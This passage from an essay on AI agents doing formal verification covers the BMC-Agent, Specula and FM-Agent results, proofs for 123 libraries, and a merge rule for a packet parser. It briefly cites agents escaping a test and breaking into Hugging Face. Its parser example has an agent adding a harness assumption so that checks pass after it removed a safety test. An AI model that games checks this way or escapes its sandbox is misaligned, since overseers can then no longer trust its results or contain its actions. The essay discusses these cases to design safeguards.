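On the 600 VibeOS functions, CBMC produced far more counterexamples than plausible bugs. BMC-Agent recorded 3,670 raw counterexamples and merged them into 785 groups. After validation, 161 distinct pairs of function and property went on to the realism audit, the last stage, which depends largely on a language model's judgement. The audit left 43 candidates for people to review.

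Sun and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it and rerunning the system on 47 functions, in which the full system had found 11 of its 21 confirmed bugs:

| Version | Candidates | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26 | 11 |
| Without the compiled test | 18 | 7 |
| Without the realism audit | 11 | 1 |
| With fixed checker settings | 6 | 2 |

Without the audit, the number of candidates fell by more than half, and all but one of the real bugs were missed. Removing a filter would normally leave more candidates, including the real bugs. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the audit's role in guiding refinement. When the audit rejects a counterexample, the language model revises the contract and CBMC searches again. Without that signal, an unrealistic counterexample can keep CBMC from finding a real one.

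These results qualify the principle that "agents propose, solvers verify". The principle holds for individual queries, because CBMC finds every counterexample and gives every clean verdict. But CBMC can't determine whether a counterexample matters or what to query next. A language model makes most of those decisions, and they strongly affect how many bugs are found. Confirmed bugs fell from 11 to two when the settings it would otherwise choose were held fixed. A user who trusts BMC-Agent's bug list because a solver produced it is therefore also trusting the language model's judgement about which failures are realistic.

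The numbers are small, and the test favours the full system because Sun and colleagues counted only bugs that the full system had already confirmed. If a reduced version found a new bug, it wasn't counted. They also kept CBMC in every version, so the table doesn't show how many bugs the language model would have found without it.

### An ordinary coding agent with TLC

Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with ordinary coding agents on five systems: the database MongoDB, the security library libspdm, and Autobahn, CometBFT and sofa-jraft, which keep copies of data consistent across machines. The two baselines were Claude Code with no additions and Claude Code with the official TLA+ instructions and tools, including model checking. Specula and both baselines used Opus 4.8 and the same prompts.

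| | Claude Code | Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Specula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 2 | 3 | 62 |
| False reports | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| SysMoBench score of the models | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Average cost, by system | $2–6 | $3–16 | $29–168 |

With the TLA+ tools, the baseline agents found one more bug and made three fewer false reports, so access to a model checker explains very little of Specula's lead. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lead to models that keep the important details of the code, scenarios that let TLC search deeper, and a larger set of invariants. They also say the baseline agents already knew TLA+ well enough but lacked feedback from running the real system.

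Neither baseline shows what an agent would find by reviewing the code alone, because all three systems wrote TLA+ models. Even the plain agent's false reports came from faulty specifications. In one, it assumed that libspdm had verified a certificate at a point where the protocol does not guarantee this. A direct review might have found more than two bugs. Specula found 249 bugs across 48 systems, 49 of them while the agent was reading code and building the model, and the other 200 through model checking.

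Specula also cost about 5 to 37 times as much to run as the plain agent, which wasn't given the same budget for repeated attempts. Specula may still have cost less per bug, at about $16. The published costs appear to be averages over the 19 modules in the five systems. If so, and if the plain agent ran once on each module, its two bugs cost between $21 and $60 each.

An independent test also suggests that telling an agent to use a formal tool isn't enough. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the blogger danluu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the Zstd compression format under 26 different instructions. Some named a formal tool, such as Kani, TLA+ or the model checker Spin, some named a testing technique, and one added nothing to the task. Each instruction got 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and its score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

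None of the instructions did much better than the others, and agents given no added instruction did well above average. At the higher effort level, fuzzing (running the program on large numbers of generated inputs) and related kinds of testing did slightly better on average than formal methods. Agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties. Agents also used the testing techniques badly. For example, they would test a feature that handles four streams of data with four identical streams, which can't reveal that the program has swapped two of them.

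The instructions were deliberately as brief as a novice might give, and the task was to write new code, not to find bugs in existing code, so the test doesn't contradict Specula's results. Specula directs its agent where to look for properties, requires it to cite evidence for them, and tests the finished model against the running system. None of this happens when the prompt is just "use TLA+".

### Corrections and weaker language models

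Specula's loops of checking and repair caught and fixed many of the agent's mistakes. Of those fixed in the conformance loop, 60.5% were in the models, 22.2% in the logging added to the code and 17.3% in the invariants. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't run Specula with the loops switched off, so these figures don't show how many bugs it would have missed without them.

They did replace the language model, on the same five systems:

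| Language model in Specula | SysMoBench score | Bugs found | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 | about $16 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 | about $59 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 | – |

With Sonnet 4.6, Specula still found more than three times as many bugs as Opus 4.8 did with the TLA+ tools alone, so a good process can partly compensate for a weaker language model. But Sonnet 4.6 read the systems less deeply and left more of their behaviour out of its models. The SysMoBench score hardly reflects this, since it fell by only seven points while the number of bugs found fell by five-sixths. Sonnet 4.6 is the cheaper language model, but it cost more per bug found.

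BMC-Agent ran on Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Current language models are considerably stronger, so the same design would probably find more today. Ordinary coding agents have also improved, so either system's advantage over them may have grown or shrunk.

### Bugs in real projects

Bug counts from real projects show that these systems are useful, but the strength of the evidence depends on who confirmed the bugs.

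Maintainers have no stake in a tool's results, so a fix they accept is good evidence. Sun and colleagues submitted 42 fixes to Linux, and maintainers had merged 14 of them by 23 November 2026. The other 28 may have been rejected or still under review. People did much of the work between the tool's report and the merged fix. They checked each report against the kernel source, wrote the patch and revised it after review.

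The 14 fixes all concern error handling and clean-up, and several correct variations on the same mistake. Six are in drivers for SPI, a common connection between a processor and its peripherals. These drivers switched off clocks or other resources even when the hardware had failed to go to sleep. CBMC has no built-in check for this, so the rule against it had to come from outside the checker. These bugs resemble the category in which BMC-Agent confirmed no bugs on VibeOS. This supports the view that a limit of the method didn't cause that result.

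In eleven other projects, Sun and colleagues confirmed 68 defects by reading the source, in most cases also with a small program that reproduces the fault. Six of the projects, with 51 of the defects, are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuous fuzzing. These 51 are weaker evidence of finding defects in heavily tested code than the total suggests, because 32 are in the bootloader U-Boot, which joined only in 2026 and has parsers that OSS-Fuzz still hardly tests. The other five projects account for the remaining 19, including two in the data-processing tool jq, whose maintainers fixed both and published a security advisory for each.

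FM-Agent found 522 bugs in systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that coding agents had written. Ding and colleagues report that the developers had already used unit tests, integration tests and reviews by several agents. Each bug has a test that triggers it in the complete program, which is stronger evidence than a reader's judgement. But the total is a weak basis for comparing FM-Agent with BMC-Agent, because they checked such different code.

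Of the 249 bugs Specula found, 207 were new and 42 were known but unfixed. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Four projects account for 46 of the 68 confirmations, while developers had confirmed none of the 15 bugs in MongoDB. Specula's claim of no false positives means that it reproduced the behaviour in the running code. That behaviour is a bug only if the invariant is right, and a developer's confirmation is better evidence of that than reproduction is.

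One of the confirmed bugs depended on an ordering of events that ordinary tests rarely produce, but TLC tries every ordering that the model allows within its search limit. GCC developers had asked the Specula team to check a proposed patch to libgomp. The patch added a faster barrier, which is a point where threads wait until all of them have arrived. The barrier stored its round number and several flags in a single integer. When it moved to the next round, it cleared the flag that marked the work as cancelled. If a cancellation arrived at that moment, some threads stopped and the rest carried on. The check took about six hours of computing and 1.5 hours of human review, and the patch's developer fixed the bug.

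Most of Specula's counterexamples are short. For the 187 bugs that TLC found by exhaustive search, the median length was nine steps, and nine out of ten had 18 or fewer. Random simulation found the other 13 of the 200 model-checking bugs. The hard part was usually building a model small enough to search but detailed enough to contain the bug.

The computing cost is low. BMC-Agent averaged 85 seconds and roughly $0.15 per VibeOS function. The dollar figure is an estimate, because the system logged the cost of only 43% of its calls to the language model, and Sun and colleagues assumed that the rest cost the same on average. The total was about $90, or just over $4 per confirmed bug. Specula's median was $57 and 3.7 hours per system. By comparison, the engineers who wrote checking setups by hand for embedded operating systems needed 87 minutes per setup. The agents' figures exclude the time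 people spent reading reports and writing patches, which may well cost more than the computing.

### Evidence that bugs are absent

Finding many real bugs doesn't show that the code without reports is correct, because a system could find hundreds of bugs and still miss most of the bugs present. Evidence that bugs are absent has to come from cases where the system reports code as safe and someone knows whether it is.

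The two sets of SV-COMP tasks contain 36 programs with a reachable error, and BMC-Agent with CBMC declared none of them safe. If it wrongly declared such programs safe 8% of the time, the chance of seeing no such mistake in 36 independent tasks would be 0.92³⁶, or about 5%, so its rate on tasks like these is probably below 8%. But these tasks already included the property to check. On ordinary code, BMC-Agent's language model has to write the contract, and a contract that is too weak is the most likely cause of a false pass.

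BMC-Agent also returned clean verdicts for many functions in mature libraries, including parts of OpenSSL that decode certificates and other structured data. Sun and colleagues regard these verdicts as results that language models alone could not provide. They are right that CBMC covered every input that the contract and the loop bound allow, whereas a language model that finds nothing may have overlooked a bug. The verdict's value still depends on whether the contract is right, which bug counts don't test.

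In VibeOS, FM-Agent found real bugs in 16 functions where BMC-Agent confirmed none. These functions could serve as a test of BMC-Agent's clean verdicts. If it recorded any of them as verified clean, the bug would show what its contract or settings had left out. The published comparison covers only bug reports, not clean verdicts.

Specula provides even less evidence that a system has no bugs. About 99% of its invariants are safety properties, so apart from deadlocks it rarely checks whether a system keeps making progress. TLC also explores most of the models only to a limited depth.

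Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, make the same distinction about a case from Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalise the company's software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. A programmer can confirm each bug without trusting the formal model. To conclude that no bugs remain, someone would have to check that the model matches the code and that the specification states the right requirements. The same checks are necessary for proofs, such as those in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which cover security properties in the compiled code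 of 123 libraries.

In the study of hand-written checking setups, researchers put known memory errors back into the code and counted how many the checks exposed. Repeating that experiment on functions that BMC-Agent has declared clean would give the first direct estimate of how often its clean verdicts are wrong.

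## Conditions for relying on agent-run verification in practice

Nobody has yet measured how often an agent is wrong when it reports a pass, but a team that uses an agent still has to decide how to act on each one. The team can treat a pass as one more test result and still have a person read every change. Or it can merge or release some passing changes without further human review, which saves more time but carries more risk.

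A passing check can replace review only for the behaviour that the checked property covers. Suppose a team has agreed on a contract for a sorting function, and an agent rewrites the function to run faster. If the new version meets the same contract for every list the program can produce, a reviewer has little left to check beyond speed and readability. If the agent instead adds an option to sort in reverse, the contract has to change, and no checker can determine whether the new contract is the right one. Merging without review therefore suits code changes that leave the specification the same, provided a person has approved that specification.

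### The case for and against

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that a language model's mistakes do no harm in a proof, because a small proof checker rejects invalid steps and the agent has to try again. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that agents also create a need for verification, because programmers understand a program less well when an agent wrote it and need some other assurance that it works. A checker also applies the same test to every change, and anyone can repeat the run.

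Kleppmann's argument covers the proof but not the statement that the agent proves. If an agent also wrote the statement and nobody has read it, a pass may mean very little. It can even do harm if a reviewer sees the pass and skims code they would otherwise have read carefully. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that someone has "formally verified" a system, because people mean many different things by the phrase.

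Verification also takes time and money. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) expects developers to skip a proof that costs more than the mistake it would prevent. For a script that formats a weekly report, ordinary tests are probably enough.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checked every step. This differs from model checking, in which a tool searches through a program's states.

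The properties came from existing fuzz tests. Each test has an entry point, a small function that passes the bytes the fuzzer generates to the library. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Trying all 2⁸⁰ ten-byte inputs at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. The proofs cover every input up to a size limit.

Two news reports, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describe the scope:

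| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 fuzz-test entry points | Code that those entry points don't reach |
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Wrong results that no assertion tests for |
| Inputs | Anything under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Processor | A model of RISC-V | Other processors, and hardware that misbehaves |
| Environment | One thread, a static binary (a program with all its libraries built in), modelled Linux and a fixed memory budget | Several threads, and libraries loaded when the program runs |

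The 64 MB limit is much less restrictive than the loop bounds that BMC-Agent uses. If a loop reads one byte at a time, a bounded checker would have to make about 64 million copies of the loop body to cover the same inputs. A proof can handle that loop by induction.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody needs to read them, but people do need to review the parts that Rocq's kernel does not check, which are the translation of each fuzz test into a property and the models of the processor and of Linux. If the Linux model granted every memory request, although the real system can refuse some, Rocq's kernel would still accept the proofs, but a library could crash the first time Linux refused it memory. Anthropic is publishing trusted components that it had kept private, and EconoTimes notes that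 it has invited others to verify the work.

Anyone who relies on the result must also check that it applies to the program they run. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML. If an input crashed the original code, the proof can hold only for the repaired version, not for an older release. The proof also doesn't apply to a build for x86, the processor family in most servers and desktop computers. Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Like Anthropic's proof, it concerns the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

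The absence of crashes is a weak guarantee, since a decompressor that always returned an empty file would never crash. For one component, the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format, Claude proved that the implementation follows RFC 1950, the published standard. This is a much stronger claim, but it requires more review because someone has to compare the formal version of the standard with the original.

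### What a fully agent-driven run establishes

In Anthropic's project, the fuzz tests already existed, and the agents turned them into properties. Boris Cherny's run on the Claude Agent SDK left far more to Opus 5.5. According to Tolmach and Klaus, some readers took his report of 16 bug-fixing changes from that run to show that verification now required only a prompt, while others objected that nobody knew what such proofs verified.

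Tolmach and Klaus call the method excellent for finding bugs, but argue that the specification is now the bottleneck. Their example is a concurrent queue, which several threads share. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations are indivisible. An agent working alone makes all these decisions, and the proof checker accepts whatever the agent chooses.

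Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from FaithformBench, a study of systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The system received a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's translation declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption can never hold and the false conclusion becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, though its versions were faithful to the originals only 60.5% of the time.

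Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells audits and formal proofs and advertises that its experts define the invariants before they touch the code, so it profits from the view that specifications need expert attention. But most of the evidence comes from other researchers, and it agrees with the results from SysMoBench and the vericoding benchmark.

One remedy they suggest also requires no expert. If the formal model can run, software can feed the same generated inputs to the model and the real program, then compare the results. Anthropic's project used this kind of test on an interpreter that Claude wrote for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of CPython, the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. Such a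 comparison can't prove that the two always agree, but it doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of Python.

The dispute matters more for Cherny's fixes than for the bugs. A test can show that a particular failure no longer occurs, but the claim that the fix broke nothing else depends on the agent's model unless other tests cover the same code.

### When one language model fills every role

Suppose a network protocol gives each record a length byte that counts the whole record, including the length byte itself. A language model misreads the standard and assumes the byte counts only the data. It writes a parser and a contract that both contain this mistake, then an audit that finds the two consistent. The checker correctly reports that the parser meets its contract, but the parser misreads every real record.

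Separate agents that run on the same language model may all misread the same sentence. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faults in Verus specifications written by language models. A language model from another developer may do better, though it was probably trained on much of the same text.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used both a second agent and an outside reference to check an agent's work. They had Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean. Before anyone tried to prove anything about a copy, software tested it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent that hadn't written the copy then had to approve the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. The second agent might misunderstand a function in the same way as the first,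 but real Python's output doesn't depend on either agent.

For a parser, the outside reference could be a set of recorded packets, an older implementation or a person who has read the standard. Without any of these, agreement between the code, the contract and the audit shows only that the language model was consistent.

### Results that go out of date

A verdict applies to one version of the code, the harness and the settings. If any of these changes, the simplest safeguard is to run the checker again. BMC-Agent averages 85 seconds per function, which is fast enough for a team to recheck every affected function on every change.

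Changes outside the files under check are harder to handle. If a caller stops testing the length of a buffer before it calls read_u32, read_u32 itself is unchanged and its old pass still looks valid. A formal copy can also go out of date. Lean rechecks all of Andrews and Zhang's proofs on every build, but those proofs are about the Lean copy, so if CPython's developers change the original function, the proofs will still pass until someone updates the copy or repeats the tests against the new Python.

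Some judgements can't be rerun, such as an agent's conclusion that every caller checks the length first. For these, Matsakis uses evidence files. When an agent decides that the program meets a requirement, it writes down its reasoning and lists the functions, tests or documents it relied on. Each time someone proposes a change, ordinary software checks that the file exists and that the listed inputs are the same. If any input has changed, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. Matsakis's tool, Habeas Codicem, also requires the list to include any function or test that the programmers have linked to the requirement.

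The software can't check the reasoning in an evidence file. Matsakis expects later agents to reread old files and find what earlier agents overlooked, even if nothing has changed. That would help, but a file can also omit code added after it was written. If a programmer adds a new caller, it won't be on the file's list, so a check of the listed inputs will find no change. For an assumption about callers, the software should recompute the list of callers each time and compare it with the one in the file.

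### Permission to compile and run programs

An agent has to run code as part of verification. Building a project can execute scripts that its developers supplied, and replaying a counterexample means deliberately making a program fail. An agent with these permissions on an ordinary developer's machine could also reach passwords, private repositories and the network.

In August 2026, the evaluator METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A verification agent needs far less access than its host machine usually has. To reduce the risk of a similar breach, it can run in a disposable virtual machine that has the compiler and checker already installed but no network connection or stored passwords. It can be allowed to read the whole project but write only to a working copy.

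A separate system under a different account should have permission to merge, and it should rerun the checker on a clean copy of the proposed files.

### Reports and disclosure

When a team's agent checks someone else's code, the maintainers of that code have to deal with the results. The best figures come from AI scanning for vulnerabilities, which doesn't involve formal verification. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its language models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people had been able to review about 6,000 of them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the others may be recent or patched without Anthropic's knowledge, but fixing is clearly slower than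 finding. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

Filtering raw findings helps a great deal. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Under Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, people review reports before sending them, add suggested fixes where they can, and match the pace to what maintainers can handle. Projects that can keep up may choose to receive unreviewed reports through Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*.

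A model checker can make a bug report easier to assess, because its counterexample gives the exact input or order of events that triggers the failure. A useful report would also include the assumptions behind the check, a small program that reproduces the failure in the real code, and a proposed fix that passes the same check. A counterexample that nobody has reproduced may be spurious, and reporting it anyway leaves the maintainers to find out whether it is.

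A counterexample for software that people already use may be a ready-made attack. It should go to the maintainers privately, so that they can prepare a fix and users can install it before the details become public. Many open-source projects publish their build logs automatically. If such a project runs a model checker on every change, the log of a failed check could make the attack public before anyone has read it.

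### A merge rule for a packet parser

Consider a parser for a simplified version of the options in a TCP header. The options take up at most 40 bytes. Each has a type byte, a length byte that counts the whole option, and then any data:

```
parse(p, n):                        (n bytes, at most 40)
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        if n - i < 2: reject
        len = p[i + 1]
        if len < 2 or len > n - i: reject
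        record the option
        i = i + len
    accept
```

A person who knows the protocol approves two properties:

- For any n from 0 to 40 and any n bytes, the parser reads only those bytes and always stops.
- The parser accepts the bytes exactly when they divide into options whose lengths are all at least 2.

The word "exactly" matters because a parser that rejected every packet would satisfy a rule that only forbade accepting bad ones. The program's later handling of each option needs its own contract.

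Every option takes at least two bytes, so the loop runs at most 20 times, and an unwinding bound of 21 covers the final test of the loop condition. If CBMC verification then succeeds with unwinding assertions on, the result holds for every input the precondition allows.

The approved properties go in a directory that the agent can't change. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends a similar arrangement for Lean projects, with the theorem statements in a folder of their own, software that compares each proof with them and experts who sign off on the statements. For each proposed change, the merge system writes a verification record that contains:

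- the exact version of the parser, its callers, the properties, the harness and any stubs
- the checker's version and full command line, including the bound
- each assumption, with the name of the person who approved it
- the checker's verdict on every property, including any that it didn't settle
- the results for two planted faults, one that removes the test `len < 2` and one that replaces `len > n - i` with `len > n`

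The record then determines what happens:

| Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every property passes, the checker catches both planted faults, and only the body of the parser has changed | Merge |
| The checker finds a counterexample | Block; the agent may change the parser and try again |
| An unwinding assertion fails | Block, because the loop can run for more than 20 passes |
| The run times out, crashes or checks no properties | Block |
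| A planted fault passes | Send to a person, because the properties or the harness may be too weak |
| The properties, harness, stubs, assumptions or settings have changed | Send to a person, even if everything passes |
| A caller is new or has changed | Check it against the precondition; send to a person if the checker can't |
| The agent reports that no parser can meet the properties | Send to a person |

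Suppose an agent rewrites the loop to run faster. All the checks pass and nothing else has changed, so the new version merges without review.

Another agent removes the test `len < 2` because no normal packet contains a length that small. If the length byte is 0, `i` never increases and the loop never ends, so the unwinding assertion fails and the system blocks the change. The agent then adds an assumption to the harness that every length is at least 2, and all the properties pass. But the harness has changed, so the result goes to a person, who can see that an attacker controls the length byte and could freeze the program with one packet.

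Later, a new version of the protocol allows 60 bytes of options. The parser may now need 30 passes, so the bound has to rise to 31. The change is legitimate, but a person has to approve it because it alters both an assumption and a setting. After that, the next rewrite of the loop can again merge without review.

Releasing the parser calls for more caution than merging it, because a team can undo a bad merge before any user runs the code. The system should repeat the check on the exact version it will release and also test the compiled program, since CBMC examines the C source, not the compiler's output. A person should also reread the assumptions, including the easily forgotten one that no other thread changes the packet while the parser reads it. If the program has since begun to reuse its packet buffers across threads, none of the parser's passing checks cover what the released program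 does.
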